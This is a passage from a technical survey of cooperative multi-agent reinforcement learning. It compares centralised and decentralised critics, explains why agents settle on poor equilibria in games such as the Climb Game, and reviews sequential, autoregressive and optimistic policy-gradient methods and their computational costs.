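A centralised critic can learn every entry in the payoff table, including the 11. But when agent 1 tries action 1, the critic's value is 11, −30 or 0, depending on what agent 2 happened to do. Averaged over all nine joint actions, agent 1's gradient is

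$$\tfrac{1}{9}\left[(11-30+0)\,\nabla \log \pi_1(1) + (-30+7+0)\,\nabla \log \pi_1(2) + (0+6+5)\,\nabla \log \pi_1(3)\right].$$

An exact decentralised critic gives this same gradient, by the equal-gradient theorem. Lyu and colleagues ran the game 50 times with each kind of critic, and both methods converged to the joint action with a reward of 5. A single controller that chose both agents' actions always found the joint action with a reward of 11, because it can raise the probability of a joint action directly, whereas each actor can change only its own action probabilities.

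Claus and Boutilier had found much the same thing with Q-learning. They compared independent learners with "joint action learners", which estimate a value for every joint action and count how often the partner chooses each of its actions. To choose an action, joint action learners average the joint values over the partner's past choices. This average is close to the value an independent learner finds by trial and error, and the extra information made little difference to which joint policy the agents settled on.

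### Stopping at 5 or at 7

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The joint action with reward 5 is not an equilibrium, because if agent 1 always chooses action 3, agent 2 can raise the reward to 6 by switching to action 2. Agent 1 can then raise it to 7 by also switching to action 2. The agents are then stuck, because if either one switches alone from action 2 to action 1, the reward falls to −30. Claus and Boutilier's Q-learners moved from 5 to 6 to 7 in this way and stayed at 7.

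Actor-critic methods can also settle on a worse joint policy. Papoudakis and colleagues had agents play the Climb Game 25 times per episode. IPPO, MAPPO, and the independent and centralised actor-critic methods without clipping all scored 175 in every one of five runs, which is 7 per play. MADDPG averaged 170, as it would if four runs had settled at 7 per play and one at 6. COMA averaged 185 and independent Q-learning 195, and the spread of their scores is consistent with one COMA run and two Q-learning runs reaching 11 per play. With so few runs, these higher averages could easily be luck.

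Lyu and colleagues' agents may have stopped at 5 because policy gradients shrink as a policy becomes more certain. For a softmax policy, the average gradient on an action's parameter is the action's probability times its advantage. Suppose agent 1 always chooses action 3 and agent 2 chooses between actions 2 and 3. While agent 2 still picks action 2 30% of the time, the gradient towards it is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. Once that probability has dropped to 0.1%, the gradient is about 0.001, and the agents can stay at 5 for a very long time. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) also notes that independent policy gradient can be very slow to reach an equilibrium. The natural gradient avoids this by measuring a step by how much it changes the action probabilities instead of the parameters. It would move the agents from 5 to 7 sooner, but not from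 7 to 11.

In Claus and Boutilier's other example, the penalty game, the size of the risk matters. The team earns 10 if both agents choose action 1 or both choose action 3, a penalty $k$ if one chooses action 1 and the other action 3, and 2 if both choose action 2. Every other combination earns 0. Against a random partner, actions 1 and 3 are each worth $(10+k)/3$ and action 2 is worth 2/3, so action 2, the safe action, looks best when $k$ is below −8. Papoudakis and colleagues tested nine algorithms on an equivalent version. With no penalty, all nine earned 10 per play or very nearly. With penalties of −25, −50, −75 and −100, all nine earned only 2, whether they used centralised critics, used decentralised critics or learned only Q-values.

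The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives the highest reward, while the risk-dominant equilibrium is the safer choice for an agent that is unsure what its partner will do. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reports that independent learners that explore converge to the risk-dominant equilibrium under a wide range of conditions. When all agents share a reward, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, because any change that helped one agent would help the whole team. But an equilibrium can still be far from the best policy, as with the equilibrium with reward 7 in the Climb Game, even though the agents have no conflict of interest.

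Agents can settle on a worse joint policy even when their value estimates are exact. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a small grid world with two agents, in which the best policy is to reach the position (2, 2) as fast as possible. Staying at (4, 4) earns less but loses less if the partner strays. Agents that learned from exact values, with no sampling noise or critic error, still tended to gather at (4, 4).

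### Climbing the nearer peak

When actions are continuous, MADDPG has a further weakness. Its actors follow the critic's slope at their current actions, so they move uphill from wherever they are, even if there is a higher peak elsewhere. Wei, Wicke and colleagues (2018), in *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning*, tested this on a game with two peaks. Two agents each choose a number between −10 and 10 and receive the larger of

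$$f_1 = -0.8\left[\left(\tfrac{a_1+5}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{a_2+5}{3}\right)^2\right] \quad \text{and} \quad f_2 = 10 - (a_1-5)^2 - (a_2-5)^2.$$

The first function has a broad peak of 0 at (−5, −5), and the second has a narrow peak of 10 at (5, 5). (Wei and colleagues' printed coefficients would put the peaks in the wrong place. The formula here is the one in *Multi-agent Actor-Critic with Time Dynamical Opponent Model* (2022), which fits their description.)

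If both agents start at 0, $f_1$ is −4.4 and $f_2$ is −40, so the reward equals $f_1$. Its slope in each agent's action is −0.89, so both agents move towards −5. If the agents always choose the same number, they have to start above about 1.95 for the slope to lead to the higher peak. The slope leads to the lower peak from about four-fifths of all joint actions.

Wei and colleagues attribute the worse joint policy to averaging. MADDPG takes the partner's actions from the replay buffer, so its gradient averages over the partner's past behaviour, and an action that needs a particular response looks bad. That explanation fits the Climb Game better than it fits this game. Against a partner who chooses evenly from the whole range, playing 5 earns −3.9 on average and playing −5 earns −5.2, so averaging would favour the better peak. But the actor's update uses only the slope around its current action,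 so for an actor that starts near 0, the update never compares the two peaks.

FACMAC's centralised gradient, which evaluates the critic at the agents' current actions, would not help here, because the slope at (0, 0) points the wrong way for both agents. A single DDPG agent that chose both numbers would not help either, because it would follow the same slope. In the Climb Game, by contrast, a single controller solves the problem. MADDPG can therefore fail because its agents learn separately or because it searches locally, and both causes may be present in the same task.

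Wei and colleagues' own method, multiagent soft Q-learning, searches the joint actions broadly before committing to one. It keeps MADDPG's centralised critic, but each agent's policy proposes a joint action for the whole team and the agent carries out its own part. The policy is trained to propose joint actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, so a higher temperature $\alpha$ spreads the proposals more widely. The experiment divided rewards by ten, which made the peaks worth 1 and 0. At $\alpha = 1$, the policy should propose the higher peak only 2.7 times as often as the lower one, and it explores both. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the ratio is about 22,000.

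Both algorithms were trained for 15,000 steps, with $\alpha$ lowered from 1 to 0.001 after the first 10,000. Over 50 runs, multiagent soft Q-learning reached the higher peak 72% of the time and MADDPG never did.

The 72% result may not carry over to other set-ups. In *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which uses the same game with both agents starting at 0, multiagent soft Q-learning had only a small chance of finding the higher peak, and MADDPG again settled on the lower one. Wei and colleagues tested only one game, with one state and two agents, and they warn that proposing actions for all the agents becomes harder as their number grows.

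### Move Box

In tasks that last many steps, agents can miss a good joint plan because it requires longer cooperation. One example is Move Box, the box-pushing task from the previous section, which has a near target worth 10 and a distant one worth 100.

The agents have to keep pushing in the same direction to reach a target. If they made only a single choice between the targets, the distant one would be worth trying as soon as the partner chose it more than one time in eleven. Suppose instead that the distant target needs four more joint pushes than the near one, and an undecided partner goes along with each with probability 0.5. The distant target's reward of 100 is then worth only 6.25 in expectation, less than the near target's 10. The agents turn to the near target, and neither learns that a steadier partner would make the distant one worthwhile.

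This would explain why agents settled for the near target with both centralised history-based critics and decentralised ones. A centralised critic can learn the right value for each joint history, but that value is low while the partner does not go further.

The state-based critic did lead agents to the distant target. Its gradient is biased, so training need not stop at the same policy as it would with the correct gradient. Lyu and colleagues do not identify what in the bias helped, and a bias is not guaranteed to lead to a better policy. A more dependable remedy has to change the update deliberately, for example by making it optimistic about what partners will do.

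### What the convergence proofs guarantee

Proofs about multi-agent policy gradients generally guarantee that learning reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, or an equilibrium. The broadest results concern Markov potential games. In such a game there is one function $\Phi$ of the joint policy that tracks every agent's incentives. If agent $i$ changes its policy from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$ while the others keep theirs, then

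$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

Teams with one shared reward are the simplest case, because the team's value can serve as $\Phi$. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) lists them as an important subclass, so the guarantees below cover cooperative tasks.

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, proved that agents running policy gradient independently reach an approximate equilibrium. As with a shared return, the agents' simultaneous updates add up to one gradient step, here on $\Phi$, so learning approaches a stationary point of $\Phi$. When the other agents' policies are held fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, in which a stationary point is also an optimum. At that point no agent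 can improve by changing its policy alone, so the joint policy is an equilibrium.

The second step works for only one agent at a time. Leonardos and colleagues point out that the corresponding property fails for the agents together, because different equilibria can have different values. In the Climb Game, the equilibria with payoffs of 7 and 11 both satisfy the theorem.

The guaranteed rate of convergence is also slow. Getting within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing its policy alone, takes at most on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps with exact gradients and $1/\epsilon^6$ with sampled ones. Cutting $\epsilon$ to a tenth therefore multiplies the bound by 100 or by a million, respectively. The proof assumes that every agent observes the state and stores its policy as a table, so it does not cover neural networks or partial observations.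 *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* proves that natural gradient learners also converge to an equilibrium if their fixed step size is small enough, but that equilibrium need not be the best one either.

Agents that start near a bad stationary point can converge to it, even if their gradients are exact and they keep visiting every state. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) proves this with a small cooperative game. Two agents each move between three states, $A$, $B$ and $C$, and each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action. The agents affect each other only at $B$, where an agent's next state depends on whether its partner is there too. Only the choice between actions $a$ and $b$ in state $A$ matters, and the team does strictly better if both agents choose $a$. Yet if both start by choosing $b$ often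 enough, softmax policy gradient leads them to always choose $b$.

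## Changing the update: sequential, autoregressive and optimistic methods

Agents can reach a poor equilibrium even with exact gradients, so a better critic alone cannot get them out of it. The third view in the debate over centralised critics is therefore that the problem lies in the update, because each agent improves its policy against partners who are changing theirs at the same time. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from algorithms that keep MAPPO's critic and change only how the agents use it.

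### Two improvements that hurt together

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents each pick a number and both receive the product as their reward. Each agent draws its number from a normal distribution with variance 1 and learns the mean, which starts at −0.25 for agent 1 and 0.25 for agent 2. Agent 1 gains by raising its mean, because agent 2's is positive, and agent 2 gains by lowering its mean, because agent 1's is negative. A trust region limits how far a policy can move in one update, and here it lets each mean move by up to 1.

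| Update | Agent 1's mean | Agent 2's mean | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Only agent 1 moves | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Only agent 2 moves | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.19 |
| Both move at once | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.56 |
| Agent 1 moves, then agent 2 responds | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.94 |

The reward falls in the direction of the joint update only when the steps are large, a condition missing from Kuba and colleagues' claim. If both means move by $d$, the expected reward is $-(0.25-d)^2$, which rises until $d = 0.25$ and drops below its starting value only when $d$ exceeds 0.5. Small simultaneous steps raise the reward, as expected if the agents' separate steps add up to one gradient step on the joint policy. However, they also lead both means to 0, where the gradient vanishes and the reward is only 0. Updating the agents in turn avoids both this stopping point and the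 loss from large steps.

*ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar game with two actions. If one agent switches from A to B, the team gains, but if both switch, it gets −10. Agents that respond to each other at the same time both switch to B, then both switch back to A, and never settle. Simultaneous updates are harmless when the reward is a sum of separate contributions, because each agent's best action does not depend on what the others do.

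### HATRPO and HAPPO: one agent at a time

Kuba and colleagues' remedy is for the agents to update in turn, with each one taking into account the changes already made. It rests on splitting the joint advantage into one part per agent, as in the bound on gradient variance. Number the agents in any order, and let $Q_{1:i}(s, a_1, \dots, a_i)$ be the expected return when the first $i$ agents take the given actions and the rest follow their policies. Then

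$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ Q_{1:i}(s, a_1, \dots, a_i) - Q_{1:i-1}(s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}) \right].$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds for any cooperative game. Each bracket is one agent's advantage given the actions of the agents before it. If every bracket is positive, the joint action is better than average. Unlike DOP and QMIX, this decomposition doesn't assume that the joint value has a particular structure.

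Suppose two robots meet in a narrow corridor and the team earns 1 if exactly one gives way. Each currently gives way 45% of the time, so giving way is worth 0.55 to each robot and driving on is worth 0.45. If they updated simultaneously, both would learn to give way more often. If robot 1 instead updates first and now gives way 54% of the time, robot 2 should learn to give way less often, but its data were collected under robot 1's old policy. The algorithm corrects for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of the new to the old probability of robot 1's action.

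| Robot 1's recorded action | Share of the data | Weight | Reward if robot 2 gave way | Reward if robot 2 drove on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave way | 45% | 0.54 / 0.45 = 1.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Drove on | 55% | 0.46 / 0.55 = 0.84 | 1 | 0 |

With these weights, giving way is worth 0.46 to robot 2 and driving on 0.54, so its update changes direction. In general, agent $i$ replaces the advantage estimate $\hat{A}$ with

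$$M_i = \frac{\pi_1^{\text{new}}(a_1|h_1) \cdots \pi_{i-1}^{\text{new}}(a_{i-1}|h_{i-1})}{\pi_1^{\text{old}}(a_1|h_1) \cdots \pi_{i-1}^{\text{old}}(a_{i-1}|h_{i-1})} \, \hat{A}(s, \mathbf{a}).$$

The whole team uses one estimate of the joint advantage, whereas MADDPG trains a critic for each agent. But the factor, a product of the earlier agents' probability ratios, can vary widely in large teams. If nine agents have already updated and each has raised or lowered the probability of its sampled action by 20%, the factor for the tenth can be anywhere between 0.13 and 5.2. Matsunaga and colleagues note that the variance of such products grows exponentially with the number of agents.

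Kuba and colleagues built two algorithms on this scheme. HATRPO (heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation) limits how much an agent's policy changes in each update, measured by the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. HAPPO puts $M_i$ into PPO's clipped objective, which takes less computation.

### The guarantee, and the Climb Game

The idealised version of the algorithm never lowers the team's return. The proof extends a single-agent bound, under which a new policy's return is at least the old return plus the expected advantage, minus a penalty of $C$ times the largest KL divergence in any state. With several agents, the advantage splits into one term per agent, and the sum of the agents' own penalties is at least as large as the joint penalty. Each agent in turn maximises its own advantage term minus its own penalty. An agent that leaves its policy unchanged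 scores zero, so no agent's best score is negative and the team's return cannot fall.

Kuba and colleagues also prove that if the agents update in a random order, with every order possible, the joint policies approach Nash equilibria. Both results assume exact advantages, a full view of the state and a policy stored separately for every state. The penalty's constant is $C = 4\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, $C$ is 39,600, which permits only tiny steps. HATRPO and HAPPO replace the penalty with looser limits, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

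Even the full guarantee does not lead agents to the best joint policy. In the Climb Game, the best joint action gives a reward of 11. Suppose the agents start at random and take turns switching to their exact best responses, with agent 1 going first.

| Agent that updates | New choice | Team's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (both choose at random) | – | −3.4 |
| Agent 1 | Action 3 | 3.7 |
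| Agent 2 | Action 2 | 6 |
| Agent 1 | Action 2 | 7 |
| Agent 2 | Stays with action 2 | 7 |

The reward never falls, and the agents stop at a reward of 7, the equilibrium where Claus and Boutilier's Q-learners stayed. They also stop there if agent 2 goes first. The sequential scheme addresses interference between the agents' updates, which is a different problem from a shadowed equilibrium.

Practical versions of HAPPO and HATRPO do no better. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested both on the Climb Game. HAPPO earned 7 per play, the same as MAPPO. HATRPO earned 6, so it did not even reach the equilibrium that its theory predicts.

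### Parameter sharing and the experiments

Kuba and colleagues also argue that agents should not share parameters. In their example, an even number $n$ of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse, and nothing otherwise. Agents with separate policies can always earn 1. If the agents share a policy that chooses 0 with probability $\theta$, the expected reward is $2\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}$, which reaches its maximum of $2/2^n$ at $\theta = 0.5$. This maximum is 0.5 for two agents (as in the corridor), 0.125 for four and 0.002 for ten.

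The example applies only if the policies are identical. A shared network that also receives each agent's identifying number, as is common, can choose 0 for the first half of the agents and 1 for the second. The result is a good argument against sharing without identifiers, but has little bearing on the usual practice.

Kuba and colleagues compared their algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO, with IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG on simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents. HATRPO and HAPPO did better in every scenario, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents. HATRPO also beat versions of MAPPO and IPPO without shared parameters, so its lead does not come only from giving each agent its own network. However, the researchers varied HATRPO's KL limit from 0.0001 to 0.001 across robots but gave IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO the same learning rate and clipping range throughout, which may have favoured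 HATRPO.

They also tested two modified versions of HATRPO on two tasks, one with two agents and one with six. Sharing parameters made it worse, especially with six agents, and so did fixing the update order. Both versions still beat MAPPO, which suggests that the sequential update itself helps.

On three StarCraft II maps, all the methods won 100% of battles. Wen, Kuba and colleagues later tested HAPPO on more maps in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022), and it nearly always lost on several of the larger ones. The table gives win percentages for HAPPO, MAPPO and two versions of their method, the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT).

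| Map | HAPPO | MAPPO | MAT-Dec | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 90.0 | 72.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 73.8 | 88.2 | 83.1 | 90.6 |
| 25m | 0.6 | 100 | 86.9 | 100 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 0.0 | 93.1 | 95.3 | 100 |
| MMM2 | 0.3 | 81.8 | 91.2 | 93.8 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0.0 | 88.4 | 93.8 | 98.8 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 82.8 | 84.3 | 85.3 | 96.5 |

Despite its better update, HAPPO did poorly on 25m, which Wen and colleagues blame on its separate networks. The 25 marines are identical, so one shared network can learn from all of them and train on 25 times as many examples as each of HAPPO's. This fits with Yu and colleagues' finding that MAPPO does much worse without shared networks. HAPPO's growing correction factor may also play a part.

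### The Multi-Agent Transformer: choosing actions in order

MAT applies the same decomposition to how agents act. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, treats the team as a sequence and picks the actions one at a time. At each step it does the following:

1. An encoder reads every agent's observation and produces a representation of each that also reflects the others. The encoder learns by estimating the team's future reward, so it doubles as the critic.
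2. A decoder picks the first agent's action from these representations.
3. The decoder takes that action as an additional input and picks the second agent's action, and so on to the last agent.

During training, the data already contain every action, so the decoder can compute all the probabilities in parallel instead of one at a time, with a mask that hides later agents' actions from earlier agents. HAPPO, by contrast, has to update its agents one after another. MAT trains with PPO's clipped objective, except that each agent's probability ratio depends on the actions chosen before its own.

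Choosing in order changes which joint policies the team can express. In the corridor, robot 2 can drive on if robot 1 gives way and give way if robot 1 drives on, so the team always earns 1, even if robot 1 chooses at random. Choosing in order can also help in the Climb Game, because agent 2 can learn a separate reply to each of agent 1's actions. With the best replies, actions 1, 2 and 3 earn 11, 7 and 6 respectively. If agent 1 keeps trying all three for long enough, action 1 becomes its best choice.

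MAT gives up decentralised execution. Every observation has to reach the encoder at every step, and with 27 agents the decoder has to run 27 times before the last agent can act. Matsunaga and colleagues therefore class MAT as a method with centralised execution and argue that many real systems, such as power grids and traffic signals, cannot support the communication it needs. For a team that can communicate this freely, the fair comparison is between MAT and a single controller.

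MAT-Dec replaces the decoder with a separate actor for each agent. In the table, it did worse than the full MAT on every map except 3s5z, where both won every battle, and worse than MAPPO on 5m_vs_6m and 25m. Much of MAT's lead therefore depends on choosing actions in order. MAT's lead over MAPPO is also harder to interpret than HAPPO's, because MAPPO's actors see only local observations.

Wen and colleagues also found that MAT can transfer well to new tasks, since a sequence can have any length. They pretrained MAT and MAPPO on eight StarCraft II maps, then gave them a tenth of the usual training on new ones. On 27m_vs_30m, MAT won 71% of battles, MAPPO won 27%, and a MAT with no pretraining won 0.3%. On 5m_vs_6m, MAPPO won 22% and MAT won 19%.

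The decomposition holds for any order of agents, but the order can still affect what the network learns, because earlier agents' choices shape later ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the order a key modelling choice, and later work on variants of MAT studies it. Wen and colleagues say that the order has to change at every iteration for MAT to approach an equilibrium.

### Optimistic updates: ignoring bad outcomes

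Agents that choose at the same time can escape a shadowed equilibrium if they learn optimistically, giving less weight to bad outcomes because their partners' actions may have caused them. The idea goes back to Q-learning methods from around 2000 that raised an action's value after a good result and never lowered it after a bad one.

Zhao and colleagues brought optimism to policy gradients with OptiMAPPO, a one-line change to MAPPO that replaces every negative advantage with zero. An action becomes more likely after a better-than-average result, but a worse-than-average result has no direct effect on it. A more general version replaces each advantage $A$ with $\max(\eta A, A)$, where $\eta = 0$ is full optimism and $\eta = 1$ is ordinary MAPPO.

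When both agents choose at random in the Climb Game, the average reward is −3.4, and each outcome's advantage is measured from there.

| Agent 1's action | Average advantage | Average after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.9 | 6.0 |
| 2 | −4.2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Action 3 still looks best to agent 1 after clipping, but action 1 now trails it by about 1 instead of 10, so agent 1 keeps trying action 1 for longer. As the team improves, the average reward rises and fewer outcomes beat it. Once the average is above 7, only the joint action with a reward of 11 does.

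Zhao and colleagues tested this on the Climb Game and the penalty game. In the penalty game, the best joint action has a reward of 10 and the safe one 2. The table gives the reward per play.

| Game | MAPPO | HAPPO | HATRPO | OptiMAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb Game | 7 | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| Penalty game, no penalty | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty game, penalties of −25 to −100 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

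Two methods that encourage exploration in general, MAVEN and a version of MAPPO with noisy advantages, scored the same as MAPPO throughout. Trying more actions does not help if agents still judge the best action to be bad because of their partners' mistakes.

On the larger benchmarks, OptiMAPPO beat the other methods on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. On nine simulated-robot tasks it scored higher than FACMAC, which the researchers also regard as optimistic because it evaluates the critic at the partners' newest actions. OptiMAPPO scored 6,104 to FACMAC's 308 on a four-legged robot split between two agents, and 6,500 to 5,069 on a running cheetah split the same way. FACMAC differs from OptiMAPPO in many other ways, so the comparison with MAPPO, which has the same settings, is better evidence that optimism helps. On the robot tasks OptiMAPPO learned more slowly at first, because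 it discards all the data with negative advantages, but it usually finished ahead.

When Zhao and colleagues varied $\eta$ on the six-agent cheetah task, performance improved steadily as optimism increased. In Overcooked, a deep Q-learning method worsened as optimism increased, and the most optimistic version had the highest value estimates and the worst results, because Q-learning feeds its overestimates back into later targets. OptiMAPPO largely avoids this by estimating advantages from fresh data and leaving the critic's training unchanged.

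Optimistic methods can fail when rewards are random, because they treat bad luck as a partner's error. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 20 one time in ten and −5 otherwise, for an average of −2.5, while a safe action always gives 1. If an agent chooses between them evenly, its average reward is −0.75. After clipping, the risky action has an average advantage of 2.1 and the safe one 1.75, so the agent learns to take the risky action more often. The two advantages balance when it takes the risky action about 60% of the time. Its average reward is then −1.1, whereas always choosing the safe action would give 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a larger $\eta$ might reduce it, but they did not test this.

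They also prove that the best policy is a fixed point of the clipped update, so agents that reach it will stay there, but the proof does not show that they will reach it. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* makes optimism part of the objective instead. Its agents maximise a value that favours good outcomes, and the update follows the exact gradient of that value up to a positive scaling factor.

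### ACPO: knowing a partner's probabilities

ACPO (agent-chained policy optimisation) aims to get the benefit of MAT's ordering without centralised execution. The agents still act at the same time, but for learning, the algorithm treats each time step as a chain in which agent 1 commits first, then agent 2, and so on. Agent 2 knows only the probabilities with which agent 1 chose its action, not the action itself. If all agents see the same state, agent 2 can compute these probabilities by running a copy of agent 1's policy, with no communication. If they see different things, each agent trains an extra network to predict the earlier agents' probabilities from its own history.

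Each agent has a critic $V_i(s, b_i)$, where $b_i$ stands for the probabilities of the agents before it. Every critic except the last learns from the next one in the chain:

$$\delta_i = \gamma' V_{i+1}(s, b_{i+1}) - V_i(s, b_i) \quad \text{for } i < N, \qquad \delta_N = r + \gamma' V_1(s') - V_N(s, b_N).$$

The discount is $\gamma' = \gamma^{1/N}$, so a full pass through the chain discounts by $\gamma$. Each agent's advantage is a weighted sum of these errors, as in MAPPO, but the sum runs through the chain as well as through time.

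Matsunaga and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game in which two agents receive a reward of 5, 10 or 20 if both choose A, B or C respectively, and −20 if their choices differ. If both start by choosing A 60% of the time, independent and sequential updates both end at A, with a reward of 5. The idealised form of ACPO finds C in two rounds, even if the agents always choose A at first. In the first round, agent 2 works out its best reply to each choice agent 1 could make, including those it never makes, and learns to match each one. In the second, agent 1 sees that C now leads to 20 and switches. Agent 2 switches too, since it knows agent 1's probabilities. By the same reasoning, agents in the Climb Game would move from a reward of 7 to 11.

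Matsunaga and colleagues prove that this version converges to the best joint policy whenever all the agents see the full state. This guarantee is much stronger than HATRPO's, but the last agent needs a value for each of its actions after every combination of the earlier agents' choices. That is one value per joint action in every state, as many as a single central controller would need.

ACPPO, the practical version, gives up the guarantee. Matsunaga and colleagues prove that the gradient of the joint policy splits exactly into one term per agent, but PPO needs probability ratios that this form does not provide. They therefore optimise a substitute that treats the earlier agents' probabilities as fixed inputs and is exact only for the last agent. The substitute ignores how a change in agent 1's policy would change agent 2's reply, which is what made C attractive in the example, so ACPPO may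 not escape a shadowed equilibrium.

In the experiments, ACPPO had the same training settings as MAPPO and policies of about the same size. It beat MAPPO, HAPPO and HATRPO on every robot warehouse task over ten runs each, with the largest lead at eight and twelve robots. On the simulated robots it matched or beat the other on-policy methods. The table gives average returns and standard errors over five runs on SMACv2, the randomised StarCraft battles.

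| Scenario | HAPPO | QMIX | ACPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 15.9 ± 0.5 | 16.5 ± 0.6 | 17.0 ± 0.5 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 11.8 ± 0.6 | 14.3 ± 0.6 | 12.8 ± 1.4 |
| Protoss, 10 against 11 | 13.4 ± 0.5 | 14.5 ± 1.1 | 15.2 ± 0.3 |
| Terran, 10 against 11 | 10.6 ± 0.6 | 13.5 ± 0.7 | 14.0 ± 1.4 |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 10.8 ± 0.4 | 14.6 ± 0.7 | 13.5 ± 1.2 |

ACPPO scored higher than HAPPO in every scenario and about the same as QMIX, with most of the differences from QMIX within the noise. An off-policy version built on TD3 matched or beat MADDPG on the simulated robots.

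Matsunaga and colleagues tested where the gain comes from by removing the chained advantages and keeping the earlier agents' probabilities as an extra input. This version did about as well as MAPPO, so the chained advantages matter more than the extra input. The theory does not fully explain why they help, because the substitute objective leaves out the term that distinguishes ACPO's gradient from an ordinary one.

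## What a centralised critic costs in computation

A centralised critic takes more computation to train than a decentralised one, and the gap usually widens as the number of agents grows. MADDPG is an extreme case because each of its $N$ agents has its own critic, and every critic takes in $N$ observations and $N$ actions. The difference may be hard to notice when something else takes up most of the training time, as the simulator has in many tasks.

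### Counting weights and multiplications

Suppose each agent has an observation of 18 numbers and an action of 5, and each critic has two hidden layers of 64 units. A critic's first layer has one weight for every pair of an input number and a hidden unit, so the first layers of all the critics together hold

$$N \times N(18+5) \times 64 = 1{,}472\,N^2$$

weights. That is 13,248 for 3 agents and 1,324,800 for 30, a hundred times more for ten times the agents. The later layers add 4,160 weights per critic whatever the team size, so the total rises about 56-fold. In tasks where each agent observes all the others, the observations lengthen too, and the first layers then grow roughly with the cube of $N$.

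The table compares MADDPG's critics with others that have the same hidden layers. The last column gives the number of multiplications needed to compute values for all 30 agents at one time step.

| Critic | Weights, 3 agents | Weights, 30 agents | Multiplications, 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG: one joint-action critic per agent | 25,728 | 1,449,600 | 1,449,600 |
| One joint-action critic for the team | 8,576 | 48,320 | 48,320 |
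| One state-value critic, same input for every agent | 7,616 | 38,720 | 38,720 |
| One state-value critic, input differs by agent | 8,768 | 39,872 | 1,196,160 |
| Decentralised, one critic per agent | 16,896 | 168,960 | 168,960 |
| Decentralised, one shared critic | 5,632 | 5,632 | 168,960 |

The state-value critics here take all the observations as input. Where the input differs by agent, it also includes a second copy of the agent's own observation. Yu and colleagues preferred agent-specific input for MAPPO in StarCraft, and it needs almost as much arithmetic as MADDPG because the network has to run once for each agent. Sharing parameters saves memory, but it saves arithmetic only if the agents also share an input. A team with a single reward can therefore train one centralised critic with less computation than 30 separate decentralised ones.

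Lyu and colleagues point out that the number of features a centralised critic needs grows linearly with the number of agents at best and exponentially at worst, while the number for a decentralised critic can stay constant. The worst case is a table with an entry for every joint action. If each agent has five actions, this table needs 125 entries per state for 3 agents and about 9.8 million for 10.

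MADDPG's critics also need every agent's next action to compute their targets. If each agent draws its own batch, as in the original algorithm, every critic update runs all $N$ target actors, so updating all $N$ critics takes $N^2$ runs per sampled time step. With 30 agents and actors of 5,568 weights, that is 900 runs and about 5 million multiplications, more than three times as many as one pass through all the critics. Drawing one batch for the whole team cuts this to 30 runs, because the target actors don't change until every agent has updated. The variant in which agents infer one another's policies adds $N(N-1)$ models, or 870 for 30 agents.

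A centralised critic adds computation only during training. In operation, each agent runs only its own actor, which takes the same amount of computation in a team of 3 as in a team of 30 if the observation stays the same size. Sequence models such as MAT are an exception, since they process the whole team's observations whenever the agents act. *Oryx* (2025) describes a newer one, Sable, whose computation during execution grows in proportion to the number of agents but not with the length of the episode.

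### Where the training time goes

Counting multiplications suggests that the critics are the bottleneck, but measurements are less clear. In *Scalability Bottlenecks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Gogineni, Wei and colleagues (2023) timed MADDPG, MATD3 and a relative of soft actor-critic on predator-prey with 3 to 48 agents, using an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card and a 32-core processor. Network updates took about 35% of the training time with 3 agents and about 90% with 48.

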